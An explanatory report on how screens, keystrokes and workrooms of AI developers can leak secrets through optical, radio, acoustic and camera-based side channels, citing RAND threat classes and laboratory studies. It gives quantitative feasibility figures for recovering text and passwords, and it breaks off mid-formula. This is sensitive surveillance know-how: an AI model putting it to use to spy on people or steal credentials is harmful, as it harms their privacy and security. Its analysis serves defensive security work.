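# Protecting AI Developers' Screens, Keyboards and Workrooms from Observation

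## What can leak from an engineer's desk, and who might collect it

Information security mostly concerns networks and software, but a smaller part of it concerns the room where someone is working. Anyone who uses a computer gives off information through the light of the screen, the sound of the keys, the movement of their fingers and the faint radio noise from the cables. Specialists call each of these routes a side channel, because the information escapes as a by-product of how a device or person works rather than through the connections meant to carry it. Side-channel attacks go back at least to the Second World War, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that they have become much cheaper since.

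Companies that build advanced AI have only recently become possible targets. Writing for RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an adversary might obtain such a company's research know-how. They added six of these specifically because know-how, unlike a huge file, can pass from person to person. Three of the six involve watching and listening: over a shoulder, from outside the building, and through a device hidden inside it. Twenty experts helped with the work. The list describes what could happen, with examples mostly from other settings, and is not a record of attacks on AI companies.

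### One working session

When an engineer types a password in an open-plan office, the screen shows only dots, but the engineer's hands are in plain view. Each key also makes its own sound. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026), a master's thesis, traces that sound to the switch, the keycap striking the case, and a softer noise when the key is released. Neighbouring keys sound alike because their vibrations take similar paths through the case. Each keystroke also makes the desk vibrate, and the circuits that report the key to the computer give off a weak radio signal. Working out what someone typed from traces like these is called keystroke inference.

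The engineer then spends twenty minutes writing messages to colleagues. This leaks the same kind of information as before, but the larger amount helps a listener because English is predictable and software can check one guess against the next. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) captured typing with a nearby phone, from about three metres away, through a wall with a microphone that senses vibration, and from the background noise of online meetings. Reflected radio waves are another possible source, and *RadKey* (2026) describes a system that uses them to infer keystrokes through a wall.

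When the engineer stops typing and reads code, the screen becomes the main source of leaks. Anyone standing behind the chair can see it, and spectacles, glass walls and windows can reflect it. The display and its cable also emit radio waves as they refresh the picture, and these waves vary with its contents. Unintended signals that reveal the information equipment handles are called compromising emanations. The US government calls the study and control of them TEMPEST.

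A video call adds a camera and a microphone that the engineer has deliberately switched on. The camera may pick up reflections in the engineer's glasses, and the microphone the sound of typing. Meeting software often filters out this sound, but Okada and colleagues point out that users can turn the filter off and that some services offer it only on paid plans. Anyone within earshot also hears the engineer's half of the conversation.

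The session ends at a whiteboard. The writing is large, faces the room and sometimes a window, and tends to stay up after everyone has left. People also explain aloud what they are drawing. Their speech makes light objects vibrate, and a high-speed camera can film the vibrations.

Some programs send each keystroke as it is typed, so the timing of their encrypted network traffic can also reveal typing. Exploiting this requires monitoring the network, so it is not a physical channel of this kind.

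### Three routes out of the room

The simplest route is direct observation, in which someone sees or hears what a colleague in the room could also have seen or heard, with or without a telescope, camera or directional microphone. This includes shoulder surfing, which means watching someone's screen, keyboard or papers to read them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shoulder surfing as cheap, often opportunistic and hard to detect, especially in open offices, in shared workspaces and at conferences. Reading a reflection in a window is also direct observation, since the attacker is still reading an image.

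Equipment leaks information through signals that a person in the room would not notice or could not interpret, such as slight differences between the sounds of keys or the radio noise from a cable. An attacker needs an instrument to pick up these signals and usually software to turn them into text.

The remaining route is through sensors that the attacker controls inside the room. These may be planted recorders or ordinary devices that the attacker has broken into, such as a phone, headset, laptop, smart display, conference speakerphone or security camera. A sweep is a physical and electronic search of the room for hidden recording or transmitting equipment. It may well find nothing odd about a conference phone that is in its usual place but runs the attacker's software.

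These routes can combine. When a compromised phone records key clicks, a sensor under the attacker's control is picking up an emission from equipment. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a filter that narrows a screen's viewing angle does not make the keyboard quieter. To protect intelligence material, the US government uses rooms or buildings constructed to its own rules, called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs.

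### What there is to take

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, an access key or a login token. It is short, and its only value is the access it gives until it expires or somebody changes it.

Code is the written instructions that make the company's systems run. It ranges from a ten-line script to a training system of tens of thousands of lines.

RAND uses "algorithmic insight" to mean a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the term to ideas for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply. Their examples include the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a trained model according to people's judgements of its answers. They exclude raw data and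 anything already public.

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Companies usually store them as very large files. In a report on protecting weights, RAND (2024) estimated that those of the most advanced models take up terabytes, and expected them to grow.

How much a glimpse gives away depends mostly on how short the secret is when written down. A password fits on one line. An insight may need only a few sentences, and a listener who knows the field can fill in much of the rest. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot count on its best ideas also being the longest to write down.

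A screen shows only a few dozen lines of code at a time, so a passer-by sees just a fragment. That fragment may still reveal the main insight or contain an access key that somebody left in the file.

An observer can't collect a model's weights by watching an engineer's desk, because nobody types them or reads them through on a screen. At a few characters a second, gathering a terabyte would take thousands of years. RAND noted in 2024 that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave the building with it, whereas the size of the weights makes their theft easier to notice and prevent.

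An observer could still reach the weights indirectly, by seeing a credential that opens the system holding them, if no other safeguard prevents it. The theft itself would then happen over a network. Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them at once, whereas a stolen insight yields nothing without computing power, data and skilled staff. The insight can, however, be applied to successive generations of models.

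### Who might be collecting

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
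| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; insiders have access but far less money and skill | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
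| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND treats the classes as points on a continuous scale, and each class includes the capabilities of the weaker ones. RAND pairs each class with a grade of protection, called a security level (SL) for weights and an insight security level (ISL) for insights.

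The OC scale suits hacking better than visual observation because it measures an attacker's money, staff and skill but not their physical proximity. The definitions of OC1 and OC2 cover only information security, and physical operations and the running of human sources are first named at OC4. Yet reading a screen over someone's shoulder costs nothing, and a stranger at the next café table, with an OC1 budget or none, has a better view than a criminal gang on another continent. Similarly, the insider in OC3 has little money but may sit in the room every day.

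For the best-funded attackers, budgets can instead understate what is possible. RAND points out that a state that already owns the tools spends far less on one more operation than it did on developing the capability. A cost that would rule out a method for a small group may matter little to an agency that bought the equipment years ago.

### How to read the success figures

Experiments on keystrokes usually report success as a percentage, and one experiment can produce several very different percentages. Maurya reports most of the common kinds for a single system, which he tested on recordings from 53 people and 37 laptop keyboards.

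On keyboards new to the software, the system identified the right key 81.3% of the time (per-character accuracy) and recovered 42.6% of sentences without a single error (exact match). For a password, exact match is the relevant measure. If errors were independent, 81.3% accuracy per key would recover a complete twelve-character password about 8% of the time, and a forty-character sentence almost never. Maurya's figure for sentences is far higher, which suggests that the errors cluster, with some sentences error-free and others badly garbled, a pattern the per-key average doesn't show.

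A language model can correct some of the errors by choosing, among the likely keys, the ones that make sense together. Using GPT-4, Maurya recovered 93.2% of characters and 72.8% of whole sentences. This method depends on the text making sense. It raised exact matches by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords like those people invent, but by at most 3 for random strings. A high score on English prose is therefore weak evidence that someone could recover a machine-generated access key, which engineers often paste rather than type.

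Okada and colleagues' method does not target random passwords, and they score it by similarity instead of exact match. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many single-character corrections would turn the recovered text into the original. A score of 0.94 means roughly six corrections per hundred characters. A memo with that many mistakes is still readable, but a long password with even one mistake does not work.

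Other accuracy figures include every keystroke for which the right key is among the top few guesses. Maurya's 81.3% rises to 95.7% when the software can name five candidates for each keystroke. For a twelve-character password, that makes about 244 million possible passwords, and the true one would be among them about 59% of the time, again assuming that errors are independent. An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can test that many guesses at leisure, but the list would be nearly useless against a login page that locks after ten attempts, unless the software can also rank the candidates well.

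Software that identifies keystrokes by sound is less accurate on keyboards it wasn't trained on. In Maurya's tests, a standard audio network scored 95.3% on familiar keyboards and 58.1% on unseen ones, because it had partly learned the sound of the particular machine rather than that of the keys. His own system, designed to strip out the machine's sound, scored 98.9% and 81.3%. Attackers seldom have recordings of a victim's keyboard labelled with the key pressed, so the figures for unseen keyboards are usually more relevant. An attacker who knows which laptop a company issues could buy the same model and train the software on it. Accuracy would then probably fall between the familiar and unseen figures.

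The distances in these tests also need careful interpretation. Okada and colleagues placed their recorder about three metres from the laptop but on the same desk, which can carry vibration that would not cross the gap between two café tables. In their wall test, the sensor touched the wall. In an online meeting, the microphone is in the victim's laptop, a hand's breadth from the keys, and the listener can be anywhere.

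## How much an observer could learn in principle

Physics and arithmetic alone set some limits on what an observer can learn. Calculations of these limits mostly favour the attacker, because they assume a clear view, little interference and equipment that works as designed. They are therefore better for ruling out an attack than for showing that it is practical. They cannot show whether an attack would work in a busy office, where people scroll, stand up and block the view, or whether anyone attempts it. Evidence of attempts is hard to find because, as Scientific American's *How Hackers Can Steal Secrets from Reflections* points out, such attacks leave no odd log entries or damaged files from which researchers could estimate how often they happen.

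### What a lens can separate

Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns each point of a scene into a small disc. Physicists call this diffraction. Two points merge when the angle between them, as seen from the lens, is smaller than a limit known as Rayleigh's criterion:

angle (in radians) = 1.22 × wavelength ÷ lens diameter

For green light (550 nanometres) and a lens 10 cm across, the diffraction limit is 6.7 millionths of a radian. At 50 m that is 0.34 mm, so about six separable points fit within the height of a 2 mm letter, the size of small text on a screen.

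Six points is close to the minimum for reading. Ohnishi and Oda (2020), in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility*, start from earlier findings that people recognise letters mainly by their coarse detail, which a grid of six dots by six should be able to represent. In their test of 17 people with normal vision, letters six dots high needed more contrast than letters eight dots high, which needed more than letters twelve dots high. Beyond twelve, extra dots made no significant difference. Dots in a drawn letter are not quite the same as points that a lens can separate, so the comparison gives only a rough scale. On that scale, text seen through the 10 cm lens would be clear at 25 m (twelve points), marginal at 50 m (six) and mostly illegible at 100 m (three). To read the same text from twice as far away, an observer needs a lens twice as wide.

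A screen's apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle, measured from straight on. At 60 degrees, letters look half as wide, so a letter that spans six points in each direction when seen straight on spans only three across and six down.

Curved reflectors shrink the image much more. In *Compromising Reflections*, Backes, Dürmuth and Unruh (2008) calculated how wide a lens must be to capture all 1,024 pixels across a 30 cm screen that stands half a metre from the reflecting object. In a teapot with a radius of 7 cm, the reflected screen is only about 2 cm wide, and an observer 10 m away needs a 33 cm lens. In a human eye, the reflection is about 2.4 mm wide, and the same observer would need a 3.1 m lens. Reading seldom requires every pixel, and the lens can be narrower in proportion to the detail needed.

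Turbulent air blurs some of the remaining detail. Chan and Chimitt (2024), in *Computational Imaging through Atmospheric Turbulence*, explain that mixing pockets of warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts. The effect is invisible at close range and grows with distance and heat. Its strength is measured by a coherence length, which is roughly the lens width beyond which the air limits sharpness more than the lens does. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Super-resolution imaging based on active optical intensity interferometry*, put it at 2 to 5 cm for infrared light over 1.36 km of city. Scaling that figure with a formula from *Adaptive-optics-enabled quantum communication* (2020) gives 7 to 16 cm for green light over 50 m, assuming equally turbulent air. A 10 cm lens is therefore close to the point where the air starts to matter, and a much wider one would add less detail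 than Rayleigh's criterion suggests.

At longer distances, air turbulence limits resolution more than diffraction does. Whiteboard letters 4 cm high are twenty times the size of the screen text, so an observer could read them with the same lens from a kilometre away if diffraction were the only limit. But over that distance the coherence length falls to between 1 and 3 cm, and an ordinary long exposure would blur together points 2.5 to 6 cm apart.

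Windows and movement also reduce the detail an observer can capture. Glass lets most of the light through, but reflected daylight can hide a dim screen, and heat escaping around a badly insulated window stirs the air in front of it. Backes and his co-authors took most of their teapot pictures indoors because a temperature difference of about 20°C across such windows blurred one-second exposures. Astronomers reduce the same kind of blur by taking many very short exposures and combining the sharpest. Exposures can last several seconds if the object is stationary, but an eye's movement blurs the picture within a tenth of a second.

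Focusing is also difficult at high magnification. In *Tempest in a Teapot* (Backes, Chen and colleagues, 2009), a telescope 23.5 cm wide had a depth of field of only about 2.5 mm at 10 m, so anything slightly nearer or farther was out of focus. Software can remove much of the blur caused by poor focus or movement if it has a good record of how the blur spread a single point of light. Blur from diffraction is harder to reverse because diffraction removes fine detail altogether.

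Even so, software that treats a blurred shape as a letter can sometimes identify it from less detail than Rayleigh's criterion requires. Combining telescopes can also reveal finer detail than the criterion allows for a single lens. Liu and colleagues used two small telescopes up to 87 cm apart and eight laser beams to resolve details of 3 mm at 1.36 km, 14 times finer than one of the telescopes could have managed. Their targets were cut-out letters covered in reflective sheeting on a rotating mount, and each picture required 1,260 two-second measurements. Unlike these targets, a screen on a desk does not rotate, and its text is formed by light it emits rather than by reflected laser light.

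An observer who cannot read the text may still learn something. Backes and colleagues note that a very unclear picture can reveal which program someone is using, or which of a limited set of web pages is open. Slides use large type, and a blurred bar chart still shows which bar is tallest.

### Why a still screen is easier to receive by radio

How much an observer could learn from radio emissions depends mainly on how strong the signal is compared with the background noise. Kuhn (2005), in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, estimates that a person can read text in the reconstructed picture only if the signal is at least ten times as powerful as the noise (10 decibels, or dB).

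In free space, a signal spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB, and moving ten times farther away cuts it to a hundredth, a loss of 20 dB.

An eavesdropper can make up for these losses by averaging repeated frames of the same picture. A typical screen redraws its picture 60 times a second, even when nothing on it changes. If a receiver adds two identical frames in step, the signal's voltage doubles and its power quadruples, while the power of the random noise only doubles, so the signal gains 3 dB on the noise. Averaging N frames gains 10 × log₁₀ N dB, so 60 frames, or one second of an unchanging screen, gain about 18 dB. In free space, that would compensate for being almost eight times farther away. It would also make text readable when the signal in any single frame has only a sixth of the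 noise's power.

A page of code left open during a conversation is an easier target than the same page being scrolled, because the screen keeps emitting the same signal. Typing offers no such repetition, since each keystroke happens once. *Emission Security Limits for Compromising Emanations Using Electromagnetic Emanation Security Channel Analysis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2013) proposes separate emission limits for repeating and non-repeating signals.

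Averaging has diminishing returns, because each doubling of distance requires four times as many frames. The table converts each of Kuhn's figures for typical losses into the extra frames needed to offset it.

| Obstacle | Loss | Frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the distance in free space | 6 dB | 4 times as many |
| Twice the distance across a typical office floor, including walls | 10 dB | 10 times |
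| One double plasterboard wall | 3.8 dB | 2.4 times |
| One 20 cm concrete block wall | 7 dB | 5 times |
| One storey up or down | 9 dB | 8 times |
| Three storeys up or down | 24 dB | 250 times |
| Radio noise of a business district instead of a quiet rural site | 10 dB | 10 times |

These figures are averages, and real buildings vary widely. Kuhn found that signal strength inside a building can change by as much as 20 dB within a metre, so an eavesdropper may get much better reception by moving the antenna slightly. An ordinary wall gives little protection against someone who can wait a few more seconds. The signal is much harder to receive through several floors or from inside a room built to block radio waves.

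The number of frames an eavesdropper can average is also limited. Kuhn estimates that a screen's contents stay still for between a few seconds and many minutes, which allows between a hundred and a million frames. The receiver must keep these frames aligned. His formula implies that averaging 60 frames from a full high-definition screen requires knowing the refresh rate to about three parts in a billion, and computer clocks drift by more than that within seconds. Software can align the frames afterwards from a recording, but in 2005 the memory of recording equipment limited this method to roughly 10 to 100 frames. Kuhn expected that limit to rise as memory grew.

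Other equipment adds noise, including pulses from nearby computers that resemble the target's. Averaging weakens this noise too, unless it comes from a screen that refreshes exactly in step with the target's.

Kuhn also calculated that a device that only just met the ordinary limits on radio interference, which exist to protect broadcasts, could emit pulses that someone could receive kilometres away under ideal conditions. Typical equipment emits less than these limits allow. In the demonstrations where Kuhn reconstructed readable content, the devices emitted between about 2,000 and 50,000 times less power than the limits permit.

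### How errors add up in a password

If errors are independent, the chance of recovering a whole password is the per-key accuracy multiplied by itself once for each character.

| Accuracy per key | 12 characters | 20 characters | 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 53% |
| 95% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| 90% | 28% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 7% | 1% | Under 0.001% |

The figures apply to random passwords, where a language model can do little to correct errors. If errors cluster, as Maurya's did, the chance of a perfect recovery can be higher than the table shows.

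People type the same password repeatedly, so a listener can combine recordings, much as a radio eavesdropper combines repeated frames from a screen. Suppose software identifies 90% of keys correctly and the attacker records a twelve-character password three times. Accepting the key that at least two recordings agree on would raise the accuracy to about 97% per key, and the chance of recovering all twelve characters from 28% to 71%. This assumes that errors are independent between recordings. If the software always confuses the same two neighbouring keys, further recordings will not correct that error.

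Partial information can also be enough to recover a password. A standard US keyboard can produce 94 printable characters, not counting the space, so there are 94¹², or about 5 × 10²³, possible twelve-character passwords. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take 15 million years. If an observer can narrow each character to five candidates that include the right one, only 5¹² possibilities remain, the 244 million of the earlier example, and trying them all at the same rate would take a quarter of a second. Even if the way the system stored the password limited the attacker to a thousand guesses a second, the search would take less than three days.

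That calculation assumes that the software can detect whether the person held down Shift. If it cannot, each key could stand for either of two characters and the total rises to 10¹², which would take only 17 minutes at a billion guesses a second. An attacker can guess this fast only with a stolen file of scrambled passwords.

### How much there is to copy

A 64-character access key fits in a single photograph. Such a key can be easier to recover than the table above might suggest, because someone reading the photograph can often see which characters are doubtful. If five characters could each be either of two similar ones, there are only 32 versions to try.

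If a screen shows 50 lines of 80 characters, and each character represents one byte, displaying a terabyte of model weights (a trillion bytes) would take 250 million screens. Showing one screen a second without a break would take about eight years, and typing the same data at five characters a second would take more than 6,000. Software could display data far more densely, as patterns of dots for a camera to record, but an attacker who can run such software on the machine has already broken into it.

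Code falls between these extremes. A training system of 30,000 lines fills 600 screens, so an engineer paging through it at one screen a minute would expose all of it in ten hours. In normal work, engineers look at some parts repeatedly and others never, so an observer would probably get a copy with gaps. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard large, complex innovations as harder to steal than small ones.

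## Laboratory tests of cameras, reflections and video calls

Since at least 2008, researchers have tested how well cameras can recover the text on a screen or the keys someone presses. Unlike calculations, these tests include imperfect lenses, uneven lighting and compressed video. They may still overstate the danger, because the researchers usually choose the room and the equipment, and the volunteers know about the camera.

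Most of the attacks follow the same steps. A camera takes a picture or video, and software finds the part that matters, such as a pair of spectacles or a fingertip. The software corrects for the camera's angle and reduces blur and noise, often by combining several frames. Then a person or a program identifies the letters, keys or page layout. If the text is ordinary prose, a language model can correct some of the errors.

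### Reflections seen through a telescope

In 2008, Backes and colleagues pointed telescopes at reflections of a screen in nearby objects, including spectacles, teapots, spoons and plastic bottles, and in the user's eye. Schneier, in *Spying on Computer Monitors Off Reflective Objects*, reports that a $500 telescope made 12-point text reflected in a teapot readable from 5 m away and 18-point text readable from 10 m. A $27,500 telescope gave images of the same quality from 30 m. A Scientific American reporter used the smaller kind of telescope to view a teapot reflecting the screen of a laptop that faced away from the telescope, 10 m down a corridor. The 18-point letters in the reflection looked nearly as clear as on a laptop held in the lap.

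Code on a monitor is usually about the size of 12-point text, so the result from 5 m applies to an engineer reading code. The attacker would need a smooth object in the right place, a clear line of sight and a page that stays still during the exposure. Offices have plenty of mugs and bottles, but few spots where a stranger could set up a telescope unnoticed. Working from a building across the street would hide the telescope but add distance, window glass and moving air.

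In 2009, Backes and colleagues studied reflections in the eye again, along with the glow that a screen casts on a wall or a shirt. The glow from old tube monitors could reveal the whole picture. Kuhn's *Optical remote eavesdropping risks of CRT displays* explains that these monitors drew one pixel at a time, so the flicker on a nearby wall or face followed the picture pixel by pixel. Flat panels keep the whole picture lit, so this method does not work on them.

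*EyeQ* (2026) describes sensing through reflections in the cornea as increasingly feasible with smartphone-grade optics. Its purpose is to sense a phone user's context, which takes far less detail than reading a page of code.

### Phones and smart glasses pointed at the screen

People have photographed screens directly in real cases. How close the camera must be depends on the size of the text. A 12-point capital on a typical laptop is about 2.1 mm high and must be roughly six pixels tall in the picture to be readable. If the longer side of the picture covers a width equal to the camera's distance from the screen, a 12-megapixel phone photo, about 4,000 pixels wide, would capture readable code from up to 1.4 m away. High-definition video from smart glasses, 1,920 pixels wide, would do so only from up to about 70 cm, which is almost at the engineer's shoulder.

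Zooming in gives more pixels, but the diffraction limit still applies. A phone lens 5 mm wide can separate six points in a letter of that size only from up to about 2.6 m away. All these distances assume a sharp picture taken from directly in front, and movement or an angled view would shorten them.

Whiteboards are much easier to read from a distance. By the same calculation, smart glasses could record handwriting 4 cm high from about 13 m, the length of a large meeting room. Large text may also be a more valuable target, since a slide or diagram can summarise an idea that takes thousands of lines of code to implement.

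### Spectacles on a video call

Long, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Private Eye*, studied how much text an attacker could read from reflections in a video caller's glasses, as captured by the caller's own webcam. Under good laboratory conditions, their test readers recognised letters 10 mm high with more than 75% accuracy from a 720p webcam.

Long and colleagues then tested 20 people in their usual rooms. Each person displayed news headlines in six sizes for 30 seconds at a time, while one of the researchers, who had not seen the headlines, tried to read them from the video. The table gives the share of participants whose spectacles revealed at least one word. The letter heights listed are for a reference laptop, and the actual heights varied somewhat with each participant's screen and settings.

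| Height of capitals | Webcam's own recording | Recording through Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mm | 70% | 65% |
| 35 mm | 60% | 55% |
| 18 mm | 30% | 30% |
| 14 mm | 25% | 25% |
| 10 mm | 15% | 5% |
| 7.4 mm | 0% | 0% |

Six of the 20 participants revealed nothing at any size, two because of the angle of their heads and four because of the light. The participants had also agreed to avoid lamps close in front of their faces; such lamps would have hidden more reflections. Brighter screens did not always help the attacker, because a webcam that adjusts its exposure to a dim room can overexpose the reflection. Slow internet connections made the video worse, and below about 1.5 megabits a second Zoom mostly sent a picture only 360 pixels high.

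Code is usually displayed far below the readable size of 10 mm. Long and colleagues calculate the height of a reflected letter in pixels from the camera, the curve of the spectacle lens and the distance to the screen. By their formula, a 2.1 mm capital 30 cm from the spectacles would be about one pixel high in the more curved lenses they tested and two or three in the flatter ones. An engineer would have to enlarge 12-point text almost fivefold to make it readable.

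A 4K webcam, with three times as many pixels from top to bottom, would lower the researchers' estimated limit for readable text from 7–10 mm to about 2.3–3.3 mm. Many headings would then be readable, but code would still be slightly too small. The meeting service would also have to transmit the video in 4K.

Better recognition could also help an attacker. Long and colleagues used human readers and character-recognition software in the laboratory, and a human reader in the study of 20 people. They expected specialists or machine learning to do better. A current vision model might read somewhat smaller letters from the same video, especially in predictable sentences. It could not reliably identify a letter one pixel high, and a guess based on context may look convincing but be wrong.

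Recognising a whole page requires much less detail than reading its text. Ten of the participants each visited 25 of the 100 most popular websites, and a researcher tried to match the reflections to the list. The researcher identified 94% of the sites in the best case, but again none for two people. For one participant whose text had been completely unreadable, the researcher still identified 56% of the sites from the webcam's recording and 36% through Zoom. Pages that were mostly white with little on them were the hardest to recognise. An attacker could use this method on a company's internal dashboard only after learning what it looks like.

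### The glow on a face

This kind of recognition also works without spectacles. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, used the faint light that a screen casts on a caller's face. Different parts of the face catch light from different parts of the screen, so the pattern roughly indicates the screen's layout. Blurring or replacing the background does not remove this light, because the face stays visible.

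The researchers recorded more than 12 hours of calls by 24 students in 13 rooms. Their system, FaceTell, was 99.32% accurate at identifying which of 28 applications was open. The 28 included several that programmers use. FaceTell could not read text. In one test, a two-coloured image had to fill at least a sixteenth of the screen for its halves to be distinguishable on a face.

The test conditions favoured the system. Each student used one application at a time for a full minute, and the software corrected brief errors on the assumption that people do not switch programs every second. Without that correction, accuracy for individual programs was between 84% and 92%, depending on the type of program. The training and test pictures also appear to come from the same people, so accuracy might be lower for other people.

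Accuracy fell to 15% when the person faced two screens, and below 30% when strong light fell on the face. In dark mode, the system chose the right category out of six 64% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Huang and colleagues note that programmers may work with several monitors, and many prefer dark mode. For a typical engineer, the method would therefore be much less reliable than the headline figure, and a correct result would reveal only that a code editor was open.

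### Shoulders, hands and fingers

Typing also moves the arms and shoulders, which a webcam usually shows. Sabra, Maiti and Jadliwala (2021) tested whether these movements reveal what someone types during a call in *Zoom on the Keystrokes*. They varied the webcam, keyboard, clothing and background, and reported high accuracy. Passwords were harder to identify. *Watch and Crack* (Orenbach and Wool, 2026) reports that the method compared the movements with a list of common passwords, and the right password was among its first 50 guesses only 18.9% of the time. A random password would not be on such a list. Touch-typists, whose hands stay over the keyboard, probably reveal less than people who move a whole arm to reach each key.

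Filming the hands gives more detail. *Blind Recognition of Touched Keys* (2014) inferred taps on a touchscreen from finger movements, and it describes an earlier attack that recovered text typed on a physical keyboard from video. Orenbach and Wool recount that in 2023 Yang and colleagues recovered ordinary text typed on tablets without needing labelled recordings of the victim. Yang's group tested 16 people, used a limited set of characters and corrected the spelling with a language model. In 2024, another group inferred PINs at cash machines and payment terminals from arm posture, filmed from behind. They found the right PIN within three attempts 83.1% of the time without seeing the hand or the screen. That result is more relevant to a keypad on a laboratory door than to a laptop.

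Orenbach and Wool used ordinary Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses to film people typing passwords on phones. Their software tracks the fingertips and the phone, detects when a finger presses the screen, and estimates the probability of each key from where the finger landed. It combines those probabilities with patterns from 2.19 billion leaked passwords to list password guesses, most likely first. Processing a one-minute video took 10 to 12 minutes on a PC with a powerful graphics card.

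Sixteen people each typed 18 test passwords while the attacker sat 0.8 to 1 m away. The software counted the keystrokes correctly in 77.8% of attempts. That is the share of attempts in which its list of guesses could be useful, not the share of passwords it recovered. In those attempts, an attacker could find human-made passwords of up to 16 characters in hours to days, and random ones of up to 13 characters in under an hour. Random passwords of 14 or more characters would take centuries.

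These times are for an attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can make 10 billion guesses a second. A search that takes an hour at that speed would take more than a thousand years at a thousand guesses a second.

Several other conditions limit the attack. In further tests with two of the participants, it worked up to 1.8 m away and was less reliable from the side than from the front. The software detected every keystroke in only 28% and 33% of attempts by the two fastest typists, who were also the youngest, because their fingers moved little. Many engineers probably type more like these two than like the slower participants. All the participants sat still and had practised the passwords, and the phone and their fingers stayed in view. Laptop keys are larger and farther apart than a phone's, which should make keystrokes easier to detect on camera, but when people type with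 ten fingers, the fingers hide one another.

Even so, the equipment is now common, with Orenbach and Wool citing sales of more than 7 million pairs of the glasses in 2025. A white light on the frame blinks during recording, and the researchers left it uncovered. In 2026 Meta added a feature that disables the camera if someone covers the light, but the pairs in the experiment did not have it. The same software could also use video from a concealed phone or a security camera.

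An attacker could not simply assemble such a system from free parts. *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-Modal Touch Detection in Over-the-Shoulder Video Surveillance* (2026) tested ready-made components that needed no training. The components worked on a calibrated, staged clip of someone entering a four-key passcode but failed to recover keystrokes outside that clip. Orenbach and Wool's results suggest why. Their software trained networks on each new video and used SAM 3, a recent general-purpose vision model, to locate the fingers. For one participant, removing SAM 3 cut the success rate from 100% to 5.5%, and removing the trained networks cut it to 11.1%. Better vision models could therefore make this attack more reliable even if cameras do not improve.

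People who work in virtual-reality headsets can reveal what they type through their eye movements. *GAZEploit* (2024) describes an attack that uses the wearer's avatar, the animated face that represents them on a video call. The software detects from the avatar's eyes when the wearer is typing and estimates which keys on the virtual keyboard they are looking at. The attack does not work on someone using an ordinary keyboard, who looks mostly at the screen.

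### Speech from filmed objects

A camera can in principle also recover speech from the vibrations of lightweight objects such as crisp packets and leaves. The main obstacle is the camera's frame rate. Telephone-quality speech contains frequencies up to about 3,400 vibrations a second, and capturing them takes at least two pictures per vibration, or about 6,800 a second. A webcam that takes 30 pictures a second can follow only 15 vibrations a second, well below the pitch of a human voice.

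Specialised high-speed cameras are fast enough to record the vibrations that speech causes in nearby objects. Many ordinary cameras can also capture faster vibrations than their frame rate suggests, because they record the rows of each picture one after another, and software can treat each row as a separate sample. But the object usually moves by much less than a pixel, so the picture must be steady, well lit and not heavily compressed. A video call meets few of these conditions, and its microphone already carries the speech unless the caller has muted it. The method would be more useful against a whiteboard discussion behind glass, where an observer has a clear view but cannot hear.

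## Laboratory tests of keystrokes recovered from sound and vibration

An eavesdropper can pick up typing without a view of the screen or the typist's hands, because the sound carries around a monitor and the vibration travels through desks and walls. Researchers have been turning keystroke sounds back into text since 2004, but for most of that time they tested their software on the same keyboards they had recorded to train it. Experiments published in 2026 show how much an attacker can do without training recordings from the target's keyboard.

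### How software turns a sound into a letter

A key makes much the same noise every time someone presses it. Maurya treats a recording as that noise passed through a filter:

recorded sound = noise of the key ∗ response of its surroundings

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, the mathematical operation that describes, for example, how an echoing hall changes a voice. The surroundings include the keyboard's mechanism and case, the microphone and the room. They differ between laptops, so the same key sounds different on each.

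Most attacks begin by finding the keypresses in the recording. Software looks for sudden rises in energy and cuts out a clip of a fraction of a second around each one. Fast typing makes this harder, because one key may still be sounding when the next goes down. In *DECKER* (2026), the conference paper behind Maurya's thesis, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues tested their system on clips cut in slightly the wrong place. Timing errors of up to 10 milliseconds lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards from 81.3% to 78.5%, and errors of up to 30 milliseconds lowered it to 69.6%.

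The software then converts each clip into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. Many systems stretch out the low pitches, where keys differ most. Because spectrograms are pictures, researchers can classify them with neural networks designed to recognise images.

For each sound, the network gives every key a probability, such as 55% for M, 35% for N and 5% for B. Maurya found that most of the network's wrong predictions were keys next to the correct one.

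A language model can settle many of these doubts. The DECKER system gives each possible text a score:

score = log P(keys | sounds) + λ × log P(text)

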